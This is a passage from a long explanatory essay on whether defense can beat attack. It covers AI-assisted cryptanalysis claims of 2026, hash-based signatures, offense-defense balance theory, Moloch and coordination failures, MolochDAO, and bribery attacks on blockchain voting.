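This takes her at most about 200 steps, twice the square root of 10,000. On well-chosen curves, the number of steps in the best published attacks for ordinary computers is also roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, so a 256-bit elliptic-curve key is only about as strong as a 128-bit AES key.

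In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered a far better shortcut for quantum computers, which can work on a combination of many values at once. The shortcut relies on a repeating pattern. In the example, adding one copy of the public key to any starting point and subtracting 4,273 copies of P leads back to that point. Anyone who finds this pattern has the secret. A quantum computer can reveal it by processing all the combinations together and using interference, which cancels out most wrong answers. In *PsiQuantum’s Latest Quantum Computing Research Sheds Light on ECC Vulnerabilities*, the forum user erek reposted a 2023 research abstract estimating that a machine with 6,000 modules of 1,152 physical quantum bits each, about 7 million in all, could compute one 256-bit key every ten minutes, but nobody has built such a machine.

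Ordinary mathematics can also produce a shortcut without warning. SIKE, a candidate for protecting data against quantum computers, uses elliptic curves, as Bitcoin's signatures do, but relies on a different mathematical problem. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke it in less than an hour on a single ordinary computer, according to Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm*. They used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 without cryptography in mind. But SIKE was a young scheme, whereas mathematicians have been attacking the problem behind Bitcoin's signatures since the 1980s.

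### Getting around the mathematics

Encryption lets a defender protect many messages by guarding one key, but that key sits on a device full of ordinary software. An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* says attackers very rarely attack even bad cryptography: "They attack the implementation." Cryptocurrency thieves have generally broken into a company's computers and stolen the keys, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday*, which puts a recent theft from the exchange Binance at $6.3 billion.

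Encryption also leaves metadata exposed, such as who wrote to whom and when, and this was hard to hide even with remailers. Assange's remark about force applies to the mathematics but not to the person who has the key, whom police can threaten. In Britain, a person who refuses a lawful demand to hand over a key can go to prison for up to two years, or longer in national security cases.

Delay also favors the attacker. A software patch protects everyone who installs it from then on, but no later fix can protect an encrypted message that a spy has already copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes the resulting strategy, "Harvest Now Decrypt Later", in which intelligence agencies collect data they can't yet read and wait for a way to decrypt it. Someone who wants a medical record to stay private for 50 years therefore needs the hardness assumption to hold for that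 long.

Attackers can use encryption too. Ransomware gangs encrypt a hospital's files and demand money for the key, which would take the hospital 10¹³ years to find by search. Adam Young and Moti Yung described this use of public-key cryptography in 1996, when most cypherpunks still celebrated it as a means of defense. Encryption favors whoever holds the key, so it favors defenders only to the extent that people use keys mostly to protect their own data.

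### The quarrel over AI and elliptic curves

In October 2026 the hardness assumption itself came into dispute. The day after OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, warned that advances in ordinary mathematics might break elliptic-curve signatures before quantum computers could, in the worst case within months. According to The Block's *Crypto industry split over Justin Drake's AI warning* (2026), he advised people to move their funds in a controlled way to unused addresses. An unused address contains only a scrambled form of the public key, so a thief doesn't have the public key needed to work out the private one.

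Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, answered that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that anyone had weakened the decades-old assumptions behind these curves. He thought it irresponsible to make such claims without evidence. Buterin took a position between them. He wanted the industry to take AI-accelerated mathematics seriously and favored replacing elliptic curves with signatures built on hash functions. But he told users not to rush, saying he had lost more money to botched migrations than to hackers.

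Lindell was right about the public evidence, because proofs in other areas of mathematics are weak evidence about one particular problem. But Drake was arguing about what a sudden improvement in mathematical research might turn up. The breaking of SIKE shows that such surprises happen, though we can't infer from it how likely one is for a problem that many more people have tried to solve.

Then, within a few days around the start of December, came several announcements that were easy to confuse. One was a mathematical result that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, published on November 30 in four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattices are the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that the US government's standards institute, NIST, chose to replace the elliptic curves and other methods that Shor's algorithm would break. Some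 lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes them faster to use. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the best practical attacks don't use this structure. Anthropic's models found a quantum algorithm that does.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by independent cryptographers who saw the results two weeks before publication, describes the gain as "asymptotic", meaning that it appears only as the problem grows. In an example with invented numbers, the old attack takes 2ⁿᐟ² steps for a lattice of size *n*, and the new one takes 2 to the power of 20 × (log₂ *n*)². The new attack is far faster at *n* = 65,536, taking 2⁵¹²⁰ steps against 2³²⁷⁶⁸, but far slower at *n* = 256, taking 2¹²⁸⁰ against 2¹²⁸.

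The real standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding more components of that size. CIRG estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the weakest versions. The group expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether any improvement will work at the sizes people use. It also reports that Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. These findings don't apply to elliptic-curve cryptography, which isn't based on lattices.

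The second announcement concerned unpublished results. On December 2 the NSA and two other US government bodies stated that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds*, an article for The Record, that it was unclear whether the statement referred to Anthropic's papers. The NSA referred to more than one company, and it left its lattice-based standards unchanged. It told operators of secret and military networks to remove several cryptographic methods that cryptocurrencies use, but it had never approved those methods for such networks, and its guidance doesn't describe them as broken. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity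 fears mount* that officials or companies had "briefed" him on something important, but he couldn't give details.

The Block's *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (2026) quotes Drake announcing that AI had found a better attack on the elliptic-curve problem, one that needs no quantum computer. He acknowledged that the running time wasn't public and that he was offering "speculative best guesses". One guess was that the number of steps is the cube root of the number of possible keys, instead of the square root.

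| Attack on an elliptic-curve key | Steps for a 256-bit key | Key length that would demand 2¹²⁸ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every key | 2²⁵⁶ | 128 bits |
| Best published attack, ordinary computer | 2¹²⁸ | 256 bits |
| Drake's cube-root guess, ordinary computer | 2⁸⁵ | 384 bits |
| Shor's algorithm, quantum computer | about 2²⁶ | about 4 trillion bits |

At 10¹⁸ steps a second, 2⁸⁵ steps would take about 15 months. That would be a disaster for anyone guarding billions of dollars behind one key, but probably irrelevant to someone with $500. Defenders would still keep most of their advantage against a cube-root attack in principle, because making keys 50% longer would restore the old margin. With Shor's algorithm, however, the attacker's work grows only with about the cube of the key's length, and so does the work of an honest user who does the arithmetic in the simplest way. Longer keys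 would therefore increase the work for both sides about equally, eliminating the asymmetry that Assange and Buterin celebrated.

By December 3, the public record contained a lattice attack that was useless at real-world sizes, an official statement hinting at something else, and Drake's guess about what that might be. Nobody had shown that anyone could forge an elliptic-curve signature. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) described "the reported result" as not practical today. That is true of the lattice papers, but it can't be verified for a result no outsider has seen. The official statement makes Lindell's October position harder to maintain in full, because it refers to systems already in use and the lattice attack poses no practical danger to them.

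The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi was somewhat reassured by how the government handled the announcement. In Bloomberg's *Crypto crisis deepens as Bitcoin fails to offer refuge*, he reasons that officials who expected an immediate break would have handled it differently to avert a financial crisis. He may be right, but officials might also choose calm words because they fear such a crisis. Bitcoin fell below $51,000 that Thursday, which suggests that investors were not reassured.

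### Fewer assumptions

Encryption can remain secure in practice even if the assumption that its underlying math problem is hard to solve weakens. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, illustrates this with P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science, which asks whether finding the answers to certain problems is really much harder than checking them. If it isn't, most cryptography loses its theoretical foundation, but an attacker would still need a method fast enough to run. A related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerns how slowly any program must solve some logic puzzles, and it has apparently already been refuted. CIRG mentions in passing that OpenAI refuted it and that researchers have used this to find slightly faster attacks on structured lattices.

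Buterin expects more of this. He told Bloomberg, "We’re going to get 50 years of math in five years." His preference for hash functions follows from that, because a hash function scrambles data thoroughly and has little algebraic structure for a clever theorem to exploit. A simple hash-based signature works like this:

1. To be able to sign either "yes" or "no", you choose two random numbers, put each through the hash function and publish the two results.
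2. To sign "yes", you reveal the first number. To sign "no", you reveal the second.
3. Anyone can hash the number you revealed and compare it with what you published. A forger would have to run the hash function backwards.

A longer message needs more pairs. With 256 pairs of 32-byte numbers, one signature is 8,192 bytes long, 128 times as long as an elliptic-curve signature, and you can safely use each set of numbers only once. Newer designs reduce both drawbacks. A quantum computer could reduce the forger's search to about the square root of the number of possibilities, but doubling the output length makes up for this.

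Drake argued that the lattice papers vindicated Bitcoin's and Ethereum's plans to rely on hashes alone. The NSA disagrees, at least for its own networks. It still requires the strongest versions of the lattice standards, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them. Buterin's one-of-N trust model follows the same logic, with people in place of mathematical assumptions. Both approaches are weaker if their parts can fail together, as when one discovery breaks several schemes.

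Hashes can't replace everything. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Buterin called for new mathematical building blocks for systems that compute on encrypted data, "at least as a backup". Such systems could let researchers analyze a hospital's records without anyone reading them. Their designs rely heavily on structured lattices, so the most ambitious privacy tools that d/acc supporters hope for may depend on some of the least certain mathematics in the d/acc program.

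Switching to a safer scheme also takes time and requires the owner to act. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026) gives Drake's window of danger as 2027 to 2028, while Ethereum aims to finish its upgrades in mid-2028. According to Hindustan Times, about $100 billion in early bitcoin belongs to Satoshi Nakamoto, who has vanished, and is protected by an older, more exposed scheme. If Nakamoto is dead or has lost the keys, nobody can legitimately move it.

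### How scholars of war measure attack and defense

If Wei Dai was right that attackers have the economic advantage everywhere except in cryptography, d/acc bases its confidence in defense on the one exception. Scholars of war have studied the wider question for decades as the offense-defense balance, the cost of attacking relative to defending.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978). The dilemma is that a country arming for its own safety frightens its neighbors, who arm in turn. As a rough test of the balance between attack and defense, Jervis asked whether a country has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. He also asked whether a country is better off striking first, given the forces both sides already have.

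Against brute force, encryption passes the first test better than any weapon or wall, because a few cents of computing can offset any amount an attacker spends on guessing the key. An air filter can be an excellent purchase, but it doesn't give its owner an exponential advantage. A filter that removes 99 percent of a virus from a room still lets through 1 percent, and somebody has to replace it.

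Jervis also asked whether observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Where they can, and defense is also cheaper than offense, peaceful countries can protect themselves without alarming anyone. He considered this the safest of his four possible worlds. Much of Buterin's list, such as vaccines and ultraviolet lamps, would be easy to recognize as defensive, but Drexler's shield would be very hard to tell from an offensive weapon.

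Nuclear weapons reverse this reasoning. During the Cold War, fear of retaliation against its own cities deterred each superpower from attacking. A country that could protect its people could attack without that fear, so Jervis considered defending cities offensive in its effects, and missiles hidden in submarines stabilizing. This is a serious counterexample for d/acc, because a perfect missile shield sounds like something it should support. Buterin could answer that a shield available to every country at once would not have this effect. But somebody has to build it first, which is the problem Peterson and colleagues couldn't solve.

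Jervis also recalled how badly governments misjudged the balance between attack and defense before 1914. Despite the evidence available from earlier wars, they expected whoever attacked to win quickly, but machine guns and trenches favored the defender. Funders asked to sort technologies by their effect on that balance need better judgment than those governments had, often about inventions nobody has yet used.

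### From weapons to software

In "What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?" (2017), Rebecca Slayton argued that it makes sense to speak of a balance only between particular opponents with particular goals, not for a technology as a whole. She also argued that costs depend mostly on skill and on how well an organization manages its software. Her main case was Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. Slayton found that Stuxnet had very likely cost the attackers much more than the defenders, though many people had taken it as proof that attack is cheap in cyberspace. Both sides also valued what was at stake at about a hundred times what they spent, so costs probably mattered little to their decisions.

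On her account, giving a village clinic and a bank the same security program won't make them equally safe, because the bank can hire people to run it. Encrypted messaging partly avoids this problem because its designers build their expertise into the app, so a user who knows no mathematics gets the same protection as a cryptographer. Tools that need constant expert attention would suit d/acc much less well, even if they are purely defensive.

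In "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked instead what happens when both sides invest more. They found that in several kinds of conflict, extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. Software flaws show why. In a program with 100 flaws, attackers and defenders would each independently find some share of them, and the defenders would fix every one they found.

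- If each side finds 10 percent, the attackers find 10 and the defenders have already fixed one of those, which leaves nine to exploit.
- If each side finds 50 percent, 25 are left.
- If each side finds 90 percent, nine are left.
- If each side finds 99 percent, only one is left.

AI that helps both sides search for flaws could therefore make security worse for a while and then much better. This is one of the most encouraging arguments that encryption's advantage could extend to the rest of computing. It is also a partial answer to Dai, who judged the economics of security when neither side could find most of the flaws.

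The sums rest on the assumption that a fix protects everyone as soon as somebody writes it. If one owner in five never installs updates, attackers who find 99 flaws can use nearly all of them against those owners. Some owners can act quickly because, as the NSA pointed out, many web servers need only a change of settings. Others have to replace hardware. A US executive order of June 2026 gives agencies until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant cryptography, whereas an AI system might find a new attack in an afternoon.

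Events in 2026 offer some evidence on both sides. Anthropic gave cryptographers two weeks' notice, and several companies evidently told the government about discoveries before anyone had used them. Drake thinks freely downloadable models trail unreleased ones by months, so defenders with early access get a head start of about that length. But that head start depends on secrecy, and CBS News reports that the AI companies have recently proved vulnerable to hackers using the companies' own technology. Anyone who stole an unpublished attack would have it before most defenders knew about it.

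AI can also help defenders when its attacks fail. If a powerful model spends months on a problem and finds nothing, people have better grounds to rely on that problem. Three of Anthropic's four papers raised the company's confidence in unstructured lattices, and CIRG urged AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how hard they had tried. None of this measures whether attackers or defenders are winning. Infosecurity Magazine quotes a security executive who expects more such results because researchers are now re-examining old problems "at machine speed". He may well be right, but he doesn't count how many of those results break encryption and how many strengthen it.

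### Do mountains make people free?

Easy defense saves lives and property, and in *My techno-optimism* Buterin argues that it also helps freer kinds of government survive. One of his examples is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power, referendums settle major questions, and many citizens couldn't name the president. He attributes the country's survival partly to skillful politics and partly to its mountains. He also credits Zomia's highlands for its independence. He sees the opposite of good government on the Eurasian steppe, where armies could ride in from any direction.

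The mechanism is plausible. A community that can hold a mountain pass with a few hundred people doesn't need a large standing army, or a ruler strong enough to raise one. Its government can take time to consult people because an invader will also be slow. Jervis similarly listed oceans and mountain ranges among the things that favor defense, and thought that anarchy between states would matter much less if every country were a self-sufficient island.

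Historically, though, the two examples are weak evidence for a general rule. France invaded Switzerland in 1798 and imposed a centralized republic that lasted five years. The cantons' later independence owed much to the great powers, who recognized Swiss neutrality in 1815 because it suited them. Swiss women couldn't vote in federal elections until 1971. The Habsburgs ruled the neighboring Tyrol, which has much the same mountains, for centuries, and North Korea is a dictatorship despite being mountainous.

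In the Middle Ages, stone castles made attack slow and expensive across Europe. As Buterin's argument would predict, they kept power dispersed, but among lords, whose walls protected them from both kings and their own serfs. Cannon later helped kings bring down the walls and build centralized states. So the link between easy defense and dispersed power looks fairly strong, but whether easy defense brings freedom depends on who controls the defenses. Buterin tries to settle that in favor of ordinary people by emphasizing tools that households and small communities can control, such as air filters and private keys, which give their owners little power over anyone else.

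In James C. Scott's account of Zomia, some hill peoples captured and sold slaves, so freedom from states didn't mean freedom for everybody. Scott ends his story around the middle of the twentieth century, when roads, aircraft and telephones let governments reach the hills. The mountains' value for defense had depended on the transport of the time.

The Dutch are a better example for d/acc than either of Buterin's. Their country is flat, but they learned to flood the land in front of an advancing army, which helped their republic survive a French invasion in 1672. They made their own obstacle with dikes and sluices, much as Buterin hopes people can make new ones with ventilation, vaccines and code. But the water ruined the fields of farmers who had little say in the matter.

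### When one field stays dangerous

Attackers might keep a permanent advantage in one field even if encryption holds, software improves and filters stop most diseases. Bostrom's easily made nuclear weapon would be an example. Buterin replies that one such field need not be fatal.

A hypothetical example supports Buterin up to a point. If a world faces five independent dangers, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, its chance of getting through 50 years without one is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If defensive technology cuts the yearly risk from four of the dangers to 0.1 percent each but does nothing about the fifth, the chance rises to about 50 percent, so those defenses are clearly worth having. But even eliminating those four dangers would raise it only to about 60 percent, and nothing on his list of protective technologies would raise it further. To reduce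 the fifth danger, people would have to rely on deterrence, on controlling rare materials as they do with nuclear weapons, or on the kind of central restraint he reserves for emergencies.

His reply is weaker if the fields depend on one another, and more of them depend on cryptography than on any other field. The NSA noted in its December guidance that certificates and signatures are "a common dependency across many systems", including those that distribute software. An attacker who could forge those signatures could send a fake update to a power station, a bank or the factory that makes the vaccine.

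## Can coordination failures be fixed without a central authority?

When no defense against a weapon works, people can still agree not to build it. But each of them may gain by breaking the agreement, and if they all break it, they end up worse off than if they had kept it. Rationalists and Ethereum's developers took their favorite name for this kind of coordination failure from the same blog post, then disagreed about how to fix it.

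### Steve's fish farm

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) used "Moloch" to mean competitive pressure that forces everyone to give up what they value. He took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Moloch was a god to whom parents sacrificed their children.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, minus $1 for every farm that pollutes the lake, so if all of them pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each makes $700. Then a farmer named Steve switches his filter off. He now makes $999 and his neighbors make $699, so they start switching theirs off too, until everyone is back to zero. A farmer who turned her filter on again by herself would lose $299 a month.

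Alexander found the same pattern in arms races, science and cancer. People compete for one thing, and somebody discovers how to get more of it by sacrificing something else. Rivals have to make the same sacrifice or lose. In the end everyone ranks about where they did before, but without whatever they sacrificed.

Alexander thought four things had kept ruinous competition in check: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and people's ability to coordinate. He expected technology to weaken the first three. A factory owner has to let workers sleep, for example, but robots don't need sleep. A dictator could forbid such competition at home, but his country would still have to compete with others. Alexander therefore put his hope in what he called the Gardener, a benevolent superintelligence so far ahead of its rivals that it would not have to compete.

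*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, calls this too pessimistic because Alexander seems to assume that people are 100 percent selfish, and the outcome changes if they are 95 percent selfish. Whether that difference is enough depends on the case. Steve's pollution costs his neighbors $999 in total. If he counted each dollar they lose as five cents of his own, their loss would count as about $50 to him, less than the $299 he gains. He would have to count each dollar as 30 cents before he left the filter on. A few unselfish farmers might still save the lake if they were willing to keep watch and confront the cheats.

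### Ethereum adopts the villain

Alexander didn't think cryptocurrency would help. In the same post, he complained that its inventors were replacing human dealings with mechanisms that nobody could coordinate to stop. He predicted that people would regret this after one too many incidents with bioweapons or nanotechnology.

Ethereum's developers adopted his villain, Moloch, anyway. According to an editor's note in Buterin's collected writings, "slaying Moloch" became their catchphrase for designing incentives that help people cooperate. *GreenPilled* (2022), by Gitcoin co-founder Kevin Owocki, uses the theme and presents quadratic funding and similar tools as remedies for coordination failure.

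The developer Ameen Soleimani and several others launched MolochDAO in early 2019. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group whose rules run as a program on a blockchain. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, an entry in Internet Policy Review, lists MolochDAO among the groups inspired by an earlier, short-lived DAO called The DAO. MolochDAO's founders had noticed that many Ethereum companies needed the same open software, but none wanted to pay for it alone. Members pooled their ether and voted on grants for it. They focused first on Ethereum 2.0, the upgrade that would introduce proof of stake.

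After a vote, members who had not supported a grant had about a week to take their share of the pool and leave. Suppose ten members put in 100 ether each, and a majority approves a grant of 200. A member who objects can leave with her 100 ether before the grant is paid, whereas if she stays, her share will fall to 80. The right to leave also discourages theft. If six members vote to pay themselves the entire pool, the other four can withdraw their 400 ether first, leaving the six with the 600 they put in.

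But the same right leaves much of the original problem in place. If the grant costs each member 20 ether and the software is worth 50 ether to each, a member does best by leaving and using the software for free. MolochDAO protected its members from one another but still depended on their goodwill to fund anything. Goodwill was often enough for modest grants among people who knew each other. DAOs in general have done less well. DL News' *Vitalik Buterin* reports that their governance has struggled in recent years and that Buterin is calling for more and better DAOs.

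### A race between two laboratories

AI safety writers had described races between developers before Alexander's post. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled one in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013). In the model, each team can skimp on safety to finish sooner, and a disaster becomes more likely the more the winner has skimped. Adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can raise the danger. A decade later the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, used Alexander's Moloch to explain why executives who fear AI keep building it. His institute had just published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for at least six months.

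*LLMs as Trusted Mediators*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two laboratories that would both gain by slowing down, though neither dares to go first. Some invented payoffs show why. Each cell lists Lab A's payoff first and Lab B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races no matter what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by holding back.

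Now suppose that both labs first hand over a deposit of 2, which they lose if they race.

| With a deposit of 2 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Holding back is now better for A whether B holds back (3 against 2) or not (0 against −1), and the same is true for B. If the contract takes effect only when both labs have signed, both have a reason to sign, because it raises each lab's result from 1 to 3.

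The contract works only if someone can observe whether a lab is racing and someone can take its deposit if it is. With a deposit of 2, inspectors have to catch more than half of the labs that cheat, because the expected penalty has to exceed the 1 that a lab gains by racing. A bigger prize also requires a bigger deposit. If winning alone were worth 100 instead of 4, the deposit would have to exceed 97, and a lab that expects to transform the world economy may not have anything that valuable to hand over.

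Inspection can itself make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind may cut just enough safety work to catch up. Inspectors should therefore report whether each lab is keeping its promises without revealing who is ahead.

Smart contracts were attractive as a fix for coordination failures because a program on a blockchain could hold the deposits and pay them out without a court. The idea interested people in both blockchains and AI safety. Buterin's 2016 essay comparing the two fields, which Spartz reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum five years later, mentions that Jaan Tallinn had suggested studying blockchains as a way to solve global coordination problems. But the program can only confiscate money, so it can't stop a lab that decides winning is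 worth more than its deposit.

### Cooperation between open books

Buterin noted in 2016 that programs can also cooperate without deposits by reading one another's code. He had set out the reasoning in *Superrationality and DAOs* (2015), starting from David Friedman's observation that most people are poor liars. Pretending to be honest takes extra thought, and the effort often shows, so people can benefit from being honest. Buterin called humans "leaky agents" because they constantly reveal something about how they make decisions.

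Suppose two labs could read each other's decision rules, and Lab A adopted the rule "hold back if the other lab has this rule, otherwise race". Two labs with this rule get 3 each. If one of them meets a lab that always races, both race and get 1 each. The rule never does worse than always racing, so a selfish lab might adopt it.

Large companies make this difficult because they can hide what they are doing behind a friendly marketing department. A DAO's rules are public, though Buterin conceded that outsiders still couldn't read the minds of the people behind the code. He also thought the method probably couldn't pay for public goods, because it works by shutting cheats out of future deals and nobody can be shut out of a public good. He called the idea crazy and warned readers not to assume that he gave it even a 50 percent chance.

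In the essay, Buterin also argued against the crypto-anarchists' plan to move all economic life online. People reveal less of themselves there, which makes it easier to cheat, and he called this perhaps one of the main arguments against the plan. His other argument was that the crypto-anarchists' world would have no way to impose very large punishments. For example, a program can take an anonymous cheat's deposit but can't send him to prison.

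To illustrate the dilemma, he quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, in which humanity has to deal with an alien AI that cares only about paper clips. This is further evidence of his early reading, since he was using rationalist examples about 18 months before his 2016 essay.

### The bribe that costs nothing

A program that holds the laboratories' deposits needs someone to report whether either laboratory raced. A single inspector would be a trusted third party. Buterin had proposed an alternative, SchellingCoin, in which many people vote on what happened and those who agree with the majority get a reward. If the voters can't communicate, each expects the others to choose the truth because it is the obvious answer.

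In January 2015, the computer scientist Andrew Miller thought of a way to break this, and Buterin explained it in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015). *P* is the voters' usual reward, and epsilon is any small extra amount. Suppose Lab A has raced, there are 101 voters, and the reward is $10. Lab A sets up a smart contract that promises $11 to everyone who votes "held back", but pays only if the majority votes "raced".

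| | You vote "raced" (true) | You vote "held back" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| **Most others vote "raced"** | $10 | $11 |
| **Most others vote "held back"** | $0 | $10 |

A voter earns more by lying, however the others vote. If everyone reasons like this, "held back" wins, the voters collect their ordinary rewards, and Lab A owes nothing. The voters don't have to believe that the attack will succeed, because Lab A has insured them against its failure. They do have to believe that Lab A would pay, and Ethereum is very good at making such promises believable, whether two labs are committing to restraint or one of them is committing to a bribe.

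When DanielVarga (2015) linked to the essay on LessWrong, a reader doubted that lying was the dominant choice. The doubt is justified in one narrow case, when exactly 51 voters tell the truth and 50 lie. The truthful voters get $10 each, and any of them who switched would tip the majority and still get $10, so none has a reason to switch. Lab A then has to pay the 50 liars $550. Buterin had considered a plan of this kind, in which voters collect both the reward and the bribe. But they would have to agree on who lies, and everyone would want to be a liar because lying pays $1 more.

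A better fix, which Buterin credits to Paul Sztorc, requires voters to put down deposits. The closer the vote is, the more the losing side forfeits. If a voter on the losing side of a near tie forfeits $1,000, Lab A has to promise each liar $1,011. To be believed, it must show that it has $50,550 instead of $550. The bribe still costs nothing if it works, but fewer attackers can afford to make the promise.

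Buterin pointed out that Bitcoin has the same weakness. At the time, miners earned 25 bitcoins for each block on whichever version of the record won, and nothing for blocks on a losing version. An attacker who wanted to reverse payments could start a rival version and promise miners 25.01 bitcoins for each block they added to it, payable only if that version lost. For six blocks, the promise would total about 150 bitcoins, even if miners had spent billions on machines. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), he wrote that, in general, an attack is free once the attacker is large enough to succeed, and other miners have reason to go along.

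An attacker might profit without stealing any coins, by betting that Bitcoin's price will fall. *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (2025) discusses a paper by Soroush Farokhnia and Amir Kafshdar Goharshady, who estimate that a majority of Bitcoin's mining power would cost about $6.77 billion and argue that options and futures give someone a motive to buy it. The economist Budish (2024) argues that blockchains must continually spend a large amount on security relative to what an attacker could gain. He concludes that blockchains are a very limited source of trust unless the law implicitly supports them.

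But nobody has taken over Bitcoin this way. Buterin guessed in 2015 that enough miners were altruistic to make an attacker unsure of success. A year later, after the theft from The DAO, some people predicted that miners would accept a bounty of a million ether to defeat a plan to freeze the stolen funds. Buterin told IBTimes UK in *Soft fork vulnerability means a mining oligopoly cannot engage in censorship* that they probably wouldn't, partly because taking the bounty was itself a coordination problem, in which a group of miners that moved first and alone would lose money.

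### When failure to coordinate protects people

Blockchains are secure largely because attackers find it hard to act together. Buterin turned this into a design principle in *Engineering Security Through Coordination Problems*, written in 2017 during a fight over the size of Bitcoin's blocks. One faction thought miners should have a large say in such questions because they had so much money at stake in Bitcoin's success. The other wanted to limit miners to ordering transactions. Ordinary users are safer if they have to install new software before a rule can change, because miners who want the change must then persuade a great many people to switch at once. Anyone who switches alone ends up with coins that nobody accepts.

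Buterin argued in *On Collusion* (2019) that tools that help strangers cooperate will also help people who are already conspiring. This complicates efforts to fix coordination failures. Suppose a fund pays a writer $1 whenever a reader approves of her work, and approving costs the reader almost nothing. A crook could pay 10,000 real people one cent each to approve of his work, spending $100 to collect $10,000. Checking that every account belongs to a different person wouldn't prevent this, because the 10,000 accounts do belong to different people.

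Something like this happened at Idena, a blockchain that gave each verified human one identity. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers its history from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Hidden pools of accounts soon formed. Some were cooperative, but most were controlled by "puppeteers", who at best paid participants to keep proving that they were unique people. Buterin's essay had proposed a partial defense: let people secretly replace their identity key after selling it, so that buyers can't be sure the key they bought still works.

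In *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), Vitalik Buterin argued that everyone cooperating is better than every man for himself, but that partial cooperation can be worse than either. Companies that fix prices cooperate at their customers' expense, and soldiers in a war of conquest cooperate at the expense of the people they attack. It is also hard to recognize a conspiracy from its members' actions. Suppose independent sellers would charge between $5 and $10 for a product, while a cartel would charge between $8 and $13. A price of $8.75 could come from either. A legal rule can depend on whether the sellers made a deal, but a program with only the price as input can't apply that rule.

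Buterin therefore wants designers to choose which groups can easily act together. Secret ballots make it hard to sell a vote, and rewards for whistleblowers make conspirators afraid of one another. If a conspiracy succeeds anyway, its victims need to be able to organize a response. Some users of Steem, a social network on a blockchain, organized one in 2020 after Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain, bought the company behind it. Large exchanges voted for his side with coins that belonged to their customers. The dissenting users copied the network, named the copy Hive and largely deleted the coins that had supported the takeover.

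### A treaty, a Gardener or many hands

People in both traditions want the two laboratories to hold back, but they differ over who should have power afterwards. Many in the AI-risk tradition look to binding treaties or, in the extreme case, to a single agent that nobody can challenge. Ethereum's designers look for rules that keep power dispersed and make cheating unprofitable.

Treaties have the better record on a planetary scale. The Montreal Protocol, which Buterin admires, restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals between countries that joined and countries that didn't. A country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers, so the restriction worked much like the laboratories' deposit. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined without a world government forcing them to, and the world has phased out nearly all of these chemicals. But officials could count chemical factories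 and substitutes were available, which may not be the case for a dangerous AI system.

Nobody has tried a Gardener, so the case for one rests on argument. One of Buterin's own examples supports it. Three people divide a dollar by majority vote, starting with a third each. A and B can agree to take half each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer A two-thirds to change sides, after which B can offer C two-thirds and keep a third. Whatever the division, some pair can do better by making a new deal, so no agreement is stable. Buterin takes this as a sign that there may be no final, fully satisfactory political system. Someone who fears that endless competition will erode everything people value could take it as a reason to want a power strong enough to stop that competition.

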